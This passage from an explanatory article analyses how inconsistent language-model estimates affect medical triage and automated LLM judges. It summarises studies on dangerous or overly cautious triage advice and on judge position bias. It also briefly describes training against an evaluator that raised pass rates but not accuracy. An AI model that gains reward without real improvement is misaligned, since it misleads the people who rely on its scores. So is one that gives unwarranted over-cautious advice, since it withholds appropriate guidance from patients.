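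They also tested positions from real games. When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning, yet the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 6.3% of such positions. Swapping the two players' pieces and positions caused shifts of that size in only 0.4% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move gave White a chance of checkmate.

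More computation reduced the failures, but slowly. Eight times as much search per position cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

An engine can win nearly all its games despite such errors because they are rare and often don't change its choice of move. A forecaster's average score can also hide them. Suppose a system is perfectly consistent on 999 questions out of 1,000, but answers the other with either 15% or 84%, depending on the wording. The inconsistency adds 0.345², or about 0.12, to that question's Brier score, but only about 0.0001 to the average, which is a fifth of the smallest gap between the forecasters above.

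## What inconsistency means for medical triage

An occasional answer that is far off hardly changes a forecaster's average score, but a patient usually gets only one answer. In triage, staff or software sort patients by how urgently they need care, so that answer also affects how soon the patient is treated.

### Who crosses the threshold

Suppose a hospital observes everyone whose risk of serious illness is at least 10%, and a model's estimates for one man average 12% over many runs. If single estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, he falls below the threshold 31% of the time:

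Φ((10 − 12) / 4) = Φ(−0.5) = 31%.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the figure is Φ(−1), or 16%. In either case, estimates for a patient that average 30% would almost never fall below 10%.

The harm therefore depends on how many patients sit near the threshold. If there are g patients for each percentage point of risk around it, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ points, adding up all their chances of crossing gives

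√(2/π) × σ × g ≈ 0.8σg

patients on the wrong side. With 20 patients per point, that is 64 patients for noise of 4 points and 32 for noise of 2 points. With two patients per point, it is about six and three.

Most of these patients are so close to the threshold that the decision matters little. A 10% threshold makes sense if missing a patient who needs care is nine times as bad as observing one who doesn't, because the two expected costs are then equal at a risk of 10% (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the man's true risk is 12%, sending him home has a net cost of

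0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.2,

where 1 is the cost of an unnecessary observation. For a patient with a true risk of 40%, the same mistake costs 3.0.

More noise puts more patients on the wrong side of the threshold, and those patients are also further from it on average. The total harm therefore grows with the square of the noise. In the example with 20 patients per point, the total harm is 4 when the noise is 2 points and 16 when it is 4 points.

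These calculations assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors rare. Some models' errors don't, like those of the model whose cancer trial forecasts jumped between 0 and 100. Suppose a model correctly puts a patient at 40% in most runs but answers 2% in one run out of 20. The expected loss is 5% of 3.0, or 0.15. That is more than twice the expected loss for the man at 12% (31% of 0.2, or 0.06), even though his estimate crosses the threshold far more often.

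### Close decisions and dangerous answers

Hospital doctors often face decisions that could go either way. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four cases that call for such a decision. In one, a man with heart failure has a haemoglobin level of 6.9 g/dL, just under the usual transfusion threshold of 7. In March and April 2025, they put each case five times to six models, most of them now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the medical tool OpenEvidence.

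Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 produced the same recommendation in all five runs, six split four to one, and six split three to two. Five runs can easily miss variation, because a model that recommends a transfusion 80% of the time has a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row.

The models also split three against three on two of the cases, one of which was about whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Landon and colleagues chose decisions on which doctors differ too, so a changed recommendation is not necessarily a mistake. But none of the models' answers included a warning that the case was a close call, so a doctor who asked once would not have known that the next answer might be the opposite.

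This excuse is weaker for emergency cases with a confirmed diagnosis. For *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 54 difficult cases from a Chinese hospital, three times each, between August and December 2025. Two emergency physicians scored each answer's diagnosis, next steps and treatment without knowing which model had written it. Total scores ranged from 3 to 15.

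GPT-5.1's average score was 12.9, fourth of the six models. But its scores for the same case had an average standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for the other models, and in one case they differed by 11 points. Some of this variation comes from the scoring, because the physicians' totals for the same answer typically differed by almost 2 points, which leaves an error of about 0.9 points in their average. This error could explain much of the variation in the other models' scores, but only a small part of GPT-5.1's.

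The physicians rated 44 of the 972 answers as dangerous. These came from 34 combinations of model and case, 31 of which also had at least one safe answer among the three runs. GPT-5.1 gave 12 dangerous answers, each about a different case. If every one of its answers had the same 7.4% chance of being dangerous, about ten cases would have one dangerous answer and one case would have more. The results are close to that, so they don't suggest that the danger was limited to a few recognizable cases. Testing each case only once would have found about four of the 12.

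One patient, a 76-year-old man, had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggest a stroke. But a difference in blood pressure between his arms and a blood test both pointed to a tear in the wall of the aorta. Drugs that prevent clots help many stroke patients but can kill someone with such a tear, so whether to give them here was not a close decision under any sensible threshold. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models with the fewest dangerous answers overall, each considered the tear in two of three runs, but left it out and recommended anti-clotting drugs in the other.

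### Asking again ten days later

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three newer models 150 patients' questions about breathing problems, then asked every question again about ten days later (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). A third of the questions described emergencies. Lung specialists assigned each answer one of five triage levels, from calling an ambulance to managing at home, and judged whether the advice was acceptable.

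| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice in substance both times | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Major change in triage level | 1.3% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Unacceptable advice, first round | 12.0% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Emergencies rated as less urgent, first round | 8% | 16% | 22% |

A major change means a difference of at least two levels, or a switch between emergency care and home or routine care. The researchers used the models' public websites, where developers can change the system without notice, so some of the differences may come from system changes rather than resampling noise.

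When a model gave unacceptable advice in the first round, it usually did so again in the second. Xiao and colleagues' chance-corrected figures for agreement between the rounds imply that about 15 of ChatGPT-5.5's 18 unacceptable first answers were followed by another unacceptable one, as were about 28 of Grok 4.1's 39. In the emergency cases, by contrast, dangerous answers usually appeared in some runs but not others. The standard for acceptable advice was stricter, though. An answer could fail for leaving out an important warning sign, which a model may do every time.

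A smaller 2026 test, *Large language models for late-life depression*, compared 30 pairs of repeated answers per model and found more variation. Major changes in triage level occurred in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. With so few pairs, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

### ChatGPT Health and the line between two categories

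In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 16 variations of each of the 60 texts by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a comment from a friend or relative, and adding an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. The system had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

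The model chose too low a triage level in 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%). All 64 came from just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, none of the 128 answers was too low. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model chooses too low a level in emergencies generally.

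Comments, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, clearly affected the advice in borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. The advice differed from the answer to the basic version in 13.3% of texts with a comment and 3.3% of texts without one. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is about what chance would give, although this majority is emphasised in the paper's summary. Almost all the shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range.

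Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each variation only once, which makes individual differences hard to interpret. In the diabetes case with test results, the advice was not urgent enough in one of eight versions with a white patient and four of eight with a Black patient. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Across all the cases, race had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important one.

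In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the basic version of each of the 60 texts to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also asked a language model to rewrite the texts in the style of a patient's message without changing any facts. A clinician found that eight of the 60 rewrites had altered the urgency or the content, and the researchers replaced those eight.

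| Text and answer format | Correct level, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, one of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message, one of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

The new wording made little difference to how the models rated the emergencies as long as they answered with a letter. Letting them answer freely more than doubled the share of emergencies rated too low. In each of those answers, the model had recommended same-day care. The scale had no such level, so the two language models grading the answers counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "now". Much of the apparent danger therefore came from the missing level. Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is much better advice than waiting two days.

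Repeating a question in the same format would not reveal this kind of inconsistency. In another experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on an asthma case of their own. The model recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

Results from one product also don't carry over to another. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used the same 60 texts and found that OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution.

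### Letting agreement decide who sees a clinician

If a model gives dangerous answers in some runs but not others, a hospital could run it several times and send the patient to a clinician whenever the answers disagree. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about the man with the torn aorta in one run out of three. Five independent runs would all be dangerous (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, of the time and all be safe 13% of the time. In the remaining 86% of cases, the answers would disagree and the hospital would send him to a clinician.

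Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested this idea on 551 hospital cases covering seven diseases. An open model, GLM-4.5-Air, questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and made a diagnosis. A measure called ConsistencyDx scores how similar the diagnoses from repeated runs are, using embeddings. The system kept cases with a score of at least 0.90 and passed the rest to a clinician:

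| Runs per case | Cases kept | Accuracy of kept cases | Errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

With five runs, the clinician would see 279 patients, about half the full caseload, including 49 of the 52 the model had diagnosed wrongly. The five runs used about five times as much computing as one. With only three errors among the 272 kept cases, the true error rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%.

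Agreement was a better guide to whether a diagnosis was correct than the model's token probabilities. A correct diagnosis had a higher consistency score than a wrong one in 86% of comparisons, and a higher token probability in 75%. The difference mattered more when the researchers withheld the patient's initial history and let the simulated patient make up answers. Accuracy fell from 91% to 70% and agreement also fell sharply, but token probabilities fell much less, and for pneumonia they rose.

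The filter did worse on a harder set of published case reports. Its best result was 89.9% accuracy on the 32% of cases it kept, so about one in ten of the supposedly safe diagnoses was wrong. Some of these errors arose because the official diagnosis relied on later tests. Others were consistent mistakes, such as when the model kept diagnosing bone marrow cancer in a patient who had an overactive parathyroid gland.

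The cutoff of 0.90 is also specific to this setup. At a cutoff of 0.85, changing the program that produced the embeddings raised the share of cases kept from 63% to 74% without improving accuracy. A hospital would have to choose its own cutoff using cases with known diagnoses.

### When every run is wrong

An agreement filter can't catch an error that appears in every run. Harada (2026) gives an extreme example in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The model read Japanese descriptions of people with various symptoms and chose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. Six of the 30 scenarios were urgent, such as a sudden severe headache or bleeding that was hard to stop.

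The most common action for an urgent case appeared in about 45% of runs at temperature 1 and more than 90% at temperature 0. At both settings, between 99.7% and 100% of urgent cases received too weak an action. For the sudden headache, the usual choice at temperature 0 was self-care.

The prompts included instructions to behave as a layperson and avoid medical advice, which may have led the model to predict what an ordinary person would do. The near-total failure is therefore a poor estimate of how the model would perform as an adviser, but it does show that lowering the temperature can make a check for agreement useless as a warning. A filter that compared the exact actions would have sent many of these cases to a clinician at temperature 1, but would have let most of them through at temperature 0.

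The filter's results also depend on what it compares. If it had checked only whether the runs agreed on whether the person needed emergency care, nearly every urgent case would have passed even at temperature 1, because the runs disagreed only about which inadequate action to take.

A model can also consistently recommend more care than a patient needs. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 22 OpenAI models ten times on each of 45 real requests for advice from an online community. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was more consistent than the older o1-mini, with an agreement score of 0.85 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect. But it recommended the right level of care in only 52% of its answers, compared with 74% for o1-mini. All but one of its 217 errors were too cautious.

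Taking the majority answer of the ten runs lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, because the models mostly erred in the same direction each time. Taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 points. That rule would be risky, since only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. GPT-5 with reasoning recognized them in 17 of 20 runs, so its least urgent answer would have been wrong for at least one emergency.

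### How much people disagree

Hospital staff give inconsistent scores too. *Discrepancy Between Clinician and Research Assistant in TIMI Score Calculation* (Taylor and Mancini, 2014) compared two TIMI scores for each of 501 patients with chest pain at a Michigan hospital. The emergency clinician on duty gave one score, and a specially trained nurse who had more time gave the other. Neither knew the other's score.

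The scores matched for 42.5% of the patients, differed by one point for 45.5%, and differed by two or three points for 12%. Matching scores often came from different findings, since only 29.3% of the patients had the same findings ticked on both forms.

If the clinicians and nurses were equally error-prone, these differences imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for a single score. ChatGPT's scores for a typical patient in the chest-pain study varied by only about 0.4 points between sessions, but ChatGPT worked from a finished table, while the hospital staff had to establish the facts themselves. The clinicians and nurses disagreed only once about whether a patient was 65 or older, but the clinicians recorded recent angina for only 59 of the 207 patients for whom the nurses recorded it.

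If a model scored patients from notes written by different people, both kinds of disagreement would affect the scores. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.7² + 0.4²), or about 0.8 points. Making the model perfectly repeatable would only reduce this to 0.7, so the hospital would gain more from taking better histories.

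## What inconsistency means for automated evaluators

Language models also evaluate work, most often other models' answers. An automated evaluator, or LLM judge, scores an answer, picks the better of two, or marks which items on a checklist an answer meets. The rubric is the set of instructions that defines a good answer.

An automated evaluator's score is an estimate about a case, like an estimate of a patient's risk. The case description consists of the task, the answer and the rubric. The evaluator estimates how good the answer is or, in a comparison, which answer is more likely to be better. The estimate should therefore stay the same if someone rewords the rubric without changing its meaning or swaps the order of the two answers. But no later event shows whether a score was right, so researchers usually check scores against human ratings or, for some tasks, a known correct answer.

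### Scoring the same answer again

Researchers often measure the agreement between repeated scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose an evaluator labels 95% of summaries "accurate" and 5% "inaccurate". Two runs that assigned labels at random in these proportions would disagree on 9.5% of summaries. If two actual runs disagree on 5%, alpha is 1 − 5/9.5, or about 0.47, even though the runs agree on 95% of summaries.

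Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. For SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was true to its source article. For MT-Bench, they compared two chatbots' conversations and could also declare a tie. These are the alphas across the three runs:

| Evaluator | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
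| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the models reached an alpha of 0.8, a common standard for good agreement. Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Many of those comparisons were probably close, because the alpha between different people's verdicts was only 0.48. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that nobody had asked the same people twice, so it isn't clear how repeatable a human verdict would be.

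### Why picking a winner is harder than averaging

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each table seven times. It also scored every version from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the picture.

To measure the noise, Kim had the model score all eight versions of 39 tables three times at temperature zero. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of the 312 versions, and the highest and lowest scores for a version differed by an average of 2.6 points. Noise of that size would hardly affect the average score of all 312 versions, but the same version or versions ranked best all three times for only 41% of the tables.

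Selection is harder because the versions of one table are often nearly equal in quality, so a small error can change the winner. Suppose the true quality of eight versions has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has one of 4 points. If both follow bell curves, the highest of eight values is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect evaluator would therefore pick a version 2.8 points better than average, but the noisy one gains only

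1.42 × 2² / √(2² + 4²) = 1.3 points.

The winner's score is also misleadingly high, on average 6.4 points above the mean score, because the evaluator tends to pick versions whose errors raised their scores.

To check the evaluator's choices, Kim measured each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. On financial tables, picking the version the evaluator scored highest lowered similarity by 0.006 to 0.018 compared with keeping the first version, depending on how Kim broke ties. Picking the version most similar to the correct table would have raised it by 0.019. On a more varied set of documents, the evaluator's choices achieved 20% to 28% of the possible improvement.

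Besides being noisy, the model's scores were often equal for versions that clearly differed in quality, and the model sometimes criticized a layout that was correct according to the answer key. On a smaller sample of 75 financial tables, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than random choice, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

Training on an evaluator's scores makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, much as repeated selection does. Random errors slow the learning but partly cancel out over many examples. If the evaluator always overrates a certain kind of answer, training will keep rewarding it. Kim cites an experiment by Zhou in which training against an evaluator increased the share of answers the evaluator passed, while the accuracy of the answers stagnated.

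### What repeated scoring can and cannot fix

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging helps. If R is the reliability (intraclass correlation) of one score, the reliability of an average of k scores is

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The reliability rises because averaging independent runs shrinks only the noise component of the variance.

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score GPT-5's plans for a simulated asteroid-mining mission. The evaluator checked each plan against 26 criteria and gave one point for each that it met. Across five scorings of 20 plans, the reliability of a single score was 0.748. For the average of five, the formula gives

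5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.740 / 3.992 = 0.937,

which matches the paper's figure. Three runs would already give 0.90, and ten would give 0.97, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

A majority vote can similarly improve yes-or-no verdicts. On SummaC, a vote over three runs raised the accuracy of Haldar and Hockenmaier's evaluators by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is less than the usual variation between runs, though the paper describes it as a loss of performance.

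Averaging repeated scores cannot remove an error that an evaluator makes every time. In another test, del Campo and colleagues had four models score the same 40 plans. GPT-5's ten plans averaged 19.8 points from Gemini 3 Pro but 10.8 from GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored o3's plans 3.6 points higher than its own, while GPT-5 scored o3's plans 0.8 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Running either evaluator more times would not settle which of those two sets of plans is better.

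The formula also implies a limit on how much averaging can improve agreement with human ratings. If the noise is unrelated to those ratings, averaging multiplies the correlation with them by √(Rₖ/R). For the mission plans, that factor is √(0.937/0.748), or 1.12, so a correlation of 0.50 would rise to only 0.56.

An evaluator that already gives the same score each time gains almost nothing from repeated scoring. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the answers with Llama 3 8B and 92.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. But the models' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average ratings of nine people. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so inconsistent human ratings don't explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points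 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Both evaluators are old, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so these correlations are a poor guide to current evaluators. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference verdict 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's verdicts 85% of the time when ties were left out. Its chance-corrected agreement was the highest of any model tested but still only 0.51, though people don't agree much better with one another on that test.

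### Swapping the two answers

Norman and colleagues also presented the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. Since each answer appears first once and second once, an evaluator that ignores order should pick the first position exactly half the time. Let F be the share of pairs for which the first position wins in both orders, and S the share for which the second position does. Without ties, the first position's overall share of wins is

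1/2 + (F − S)/2.

The verdict flips in F + S of the pairs, which cannot be less than the difference between F and S. The flip rate is therefore at least twice the distance from 50%:

| Evaluator | First position's distance from 50% | Minimum flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 25.0% |
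| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 38.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for agreement between repeated runs. Someone who tested them only by repeating the same prompt would have concluded they were excellent evaluators.

The true flip rate can be much higher than the minimum, because preferences for the first and second positions cancel out in the average. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four evaluators each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. Swapping the summaries flipped the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

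Resampling noise can cause some of these flips. Even with no order effect, an evaluator that picks the same summary in 80% of runs would give conflicting verdicts in 32% of swaps (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

The preferred position also depends on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it picked the second position in both orders for 273 pairs and the first for 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for one, although its preference was only 4.1 points from neutral in the MT-Bench test. A model's position bias on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on another.

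The order in which answers appear matters most when they are close in quality, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. Suppose an evaluator picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If one answer would win 95% of the time without this bias, the same shift in log odds changes its chance only to 97% when it comes first and 93% when it comes second. Developers comparing two versions of a good model mostly have close pairs, so order affects their results most.

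A common precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does with GPT-5.1. This stops an evaluator from awarding wins by position alone. But random verdicts would still agree for about half of the pairs, and even an evaluator that gives the same verdict in both orders can be wrong.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four evaluators' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference answers. The verdicts in the original order were right for 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, and for 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdict flipped. The second range is close to 50% mostly because exactly one of two opposite verdicts must be right. The first range is more informative, because it shows that 31% to 40% of the stable verdicts were wrong.

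### Rewording the rubric

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five models with five wordings of each set of instructions, at a temperature close to zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. It was highest, at 0.69, when the models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and lowest, at 0.26, when they judged the general quality of a dialogue. Kimi K2.5, the newest of the five models, averaged 0.47.

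Some of the wordings may not be equivalent. For example, a dense reply could be "understandable", as one wording requires, without being "clear and easy to comprehend", as another does. When human annotators rated how far pairs of instructions required the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100.

But ten people who worked from the same sets of instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so differences in meaning probably explain only part of the models' disagreement. Temperature also affects consistency. At a temperature of 0.7, the models had a kappa of only 0.39 when identical instructions were repeated, about as low as when the instructions were reworded at a temperature near zero.

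Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem, but they support this by comparing GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's. That comparison shows how far the two models agree, not how much GPT-5.1's scores change when someone rewords the rubric.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested reordering as well as rewording, using the older GPT-4o-mini. Scores from methods that worked directly from the rubric's text tended to shift more than scores from a method that first turned the rubric into a fixed specification. The difference was smaller when the rubric was short and simple.

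An evaluator could also pass a rewording test by ignoring the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubrics for health conversations, so the verdict on the same answer should also have reversed. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. The reversed rubrics were written by Mistral-7B, a small and old model, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. But faulty rubrics would have to be very common to explain such low rates. A test of rubrics should therefore include changes that ought to alter the score.

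Clearer rubrics may not solve the problem either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics increased evaluators' agreement with each other but not with people.

### Small gaps on a leaderboard

Leaderboards often rank models by score differences smaller than these errors. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on German public-sector tasks, partly using scores from GPT-4o mini. Repeating the scoring ten times on samples of 200 answers gave 95% confidence intervals for the average scores that were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of a typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

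Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much across GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 as across repeated runs of GPT-4o mini. The evaluators differed in how they ranked the answers as well as in strictness, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68.

Even without counting the uncertainty from the choice of evaluator, Dalerci and colleagues could not distinguish the top question-answering model from 15 others. They recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

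Messing likewise found that the choice of evaluator dominated the error in an average safety score. Differences between three evaluators accounted for 44% of the variance, and the general effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. This is compatible with the large wording effects that Subasic and colleagues found, because they measured changes in individual verdicts, which can cancel out in an average.

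A developer can also exploit the noise by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Messing estimated the effect on Chatbot Arena for 27 versions, the number that one developer had reportedly tested privately before a launch. With human voters and a typical number of comparisons per model, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 10 Elo points from luck. With one automated evaluator and one prompt instead, it would gain 41 points, a lead that normally means winning about 56% of comparisons. Averaging over three evaluators and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points.

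## Ways to make estimates more consistent

Averaging over evaluators and prompts makes leaderboard rankings depend less on luck, and a hospital could similarly average estimates for the 71-year-old woman. Many users would try lowering the temperature first, because it only requires changing one setting and needs no extra calls to the model.

### Lowering the temperature

In the example with wordings A and B, the variance was 30.7 from wording and 4 from resampling, so a single answer has a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Setting the temperature to zero would only reduce this to 5.5 points, even if it removed all the resampling noise and left the wording effect unchanged. In practice, temperature zero can do worse when two answer tokens are nearly tied. In the forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had more large gaps between wordings at temperature 0 than at 0.5, although the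 estimates at 0.5 were medians of more runs. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) also argues that sampling settings alone can't make a model's answers to different wordings agree.

Another method, used in *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025), keeps the random sampling but uses the same random numbers for similar prompts. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of answering "yes" after one note and a 35% chance after the other. With separate random numbers, the two answers would conflict 42% of the time. With shared ones, they would conflict only 13% of the time, because they differ only when the shared number falls between 0.22 and 0.35. The answers conflict much less often, but the underlying probabilities are still 13 points apart.

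### Averaging over wordings

With n_w wordings and n_r runs of each, the standard deviation of the average in the A and B example is

√(30.7/n_w + 4/(n_w n_r)).

| Design | Calls | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, once | 1 | 5.9 points |
| One wording, twenty times | 20 | 5.6 points |
| Four wordings, five times each | 20 | 2.8 points |
| Twenty wordings, once each | 20 | 1.3 points |

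The three larger designs need the same number of calls, so the only extra cost of using more wordings is writing and checking them.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share. If every version of the note makes the model overestimate the woman's risk by 6 points, the average will be 6 points too high however many versions the hospital uses. Rewrites are likely to share some errors when one program produces them all from one nurse's note. If half of the wording variance were shared by all twenty rewrites, the standard deviation would be 4.0 points instead of 1.3.

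The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining diverse prompts for this kind of averaging. It also notes that stronger models' answers may vary little between similar prompts, which would leave less to gain from using several wordings. If the wording variance were 1 instead of 30.7, the average of twenty calls would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points if they all used the same wording and 0.5 points if each used a different one.

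Averaging over rewordings is also used to measure a model's confidence in its answer. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) argues that an answer should stay stable across rewordings of the question if it is well-founded, and fluctuate if it depends on superficial cues. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested the idea on models that control robots. Averaging over reworded instructions reduced calibration error in all three sets of tasks, and the error generally fell further with more rewordings. Instructions to pick up and place objects are much simpler than patients' notes, so this result only modestly supports using the method in a hospital.

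The choice of average matters for small probabilities. The ordinary average of 1% and 11% is 6%, but averaging on the log-odds scale gives 3.4%. For 22% and 35%, the two methods give 28.5% and 28.0%. *Waste Not, Want Not* combines token probabilities in a way that is the same as averaging log odds for a yes-or-no answer. For longer texts, ordinary averaging tended to produce worse writing, because it sometimes picked words that were likely after only some of the rewordings. But a single answer of 0% makes the log-odds average 0%, so the ordinary average is safer for a model whose answers sometimes jump between 0% and 100%.

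### Asking the model to be consistent

Fluri and colleagues also tried to improve consistency by changing the prompt. In one prompt, they told the model to write down the opposite of the question and then answer both. In another, they told it to restate the question in a standard form and answer that version. If every wording led to the same restatement, the model would always answer the same question.

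The table shows the share of questions with a violation above 20 points at temperature 0:

| Instruction | Opposites, GPT-3.5 | Opposites, GPT-4 | Rewordings, GPT-3.5 | Rewordings, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.6% | 10.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Answer the opposite too | 37.1% | 2.9% | 41.3% | 17.3% |
| Restate in a standard form | 44.0% | 12.6% | 37.5% | 14.4% |

Answering the opposite question made the models' estimates more consistent between opposites but not between rewordings. The standard form was meant to make estimates consistent between rewordings, but it didn't. Fluri and colleagues found that the models didn't produce the same restatement for every wording, and they suspect that the complicated instructions also made the answers worse. They think a better prompt might work. GPT-4's change from 12.5% to 14.4% is a difference of only two questions out of 104,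 so the standard form may have had no effect on GPT-4 rather than a harmful one.

An instruction that sounds like good forecasting advice can make estimates less consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave models 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They measured conflicts by the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, gpt-oss-120b gave two neighbouring ranges 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%, which is 3.34 points more than their sum. A bettor who spreads a dollar of stakes equally over the three bets is certain to gain about 1.1 cents.

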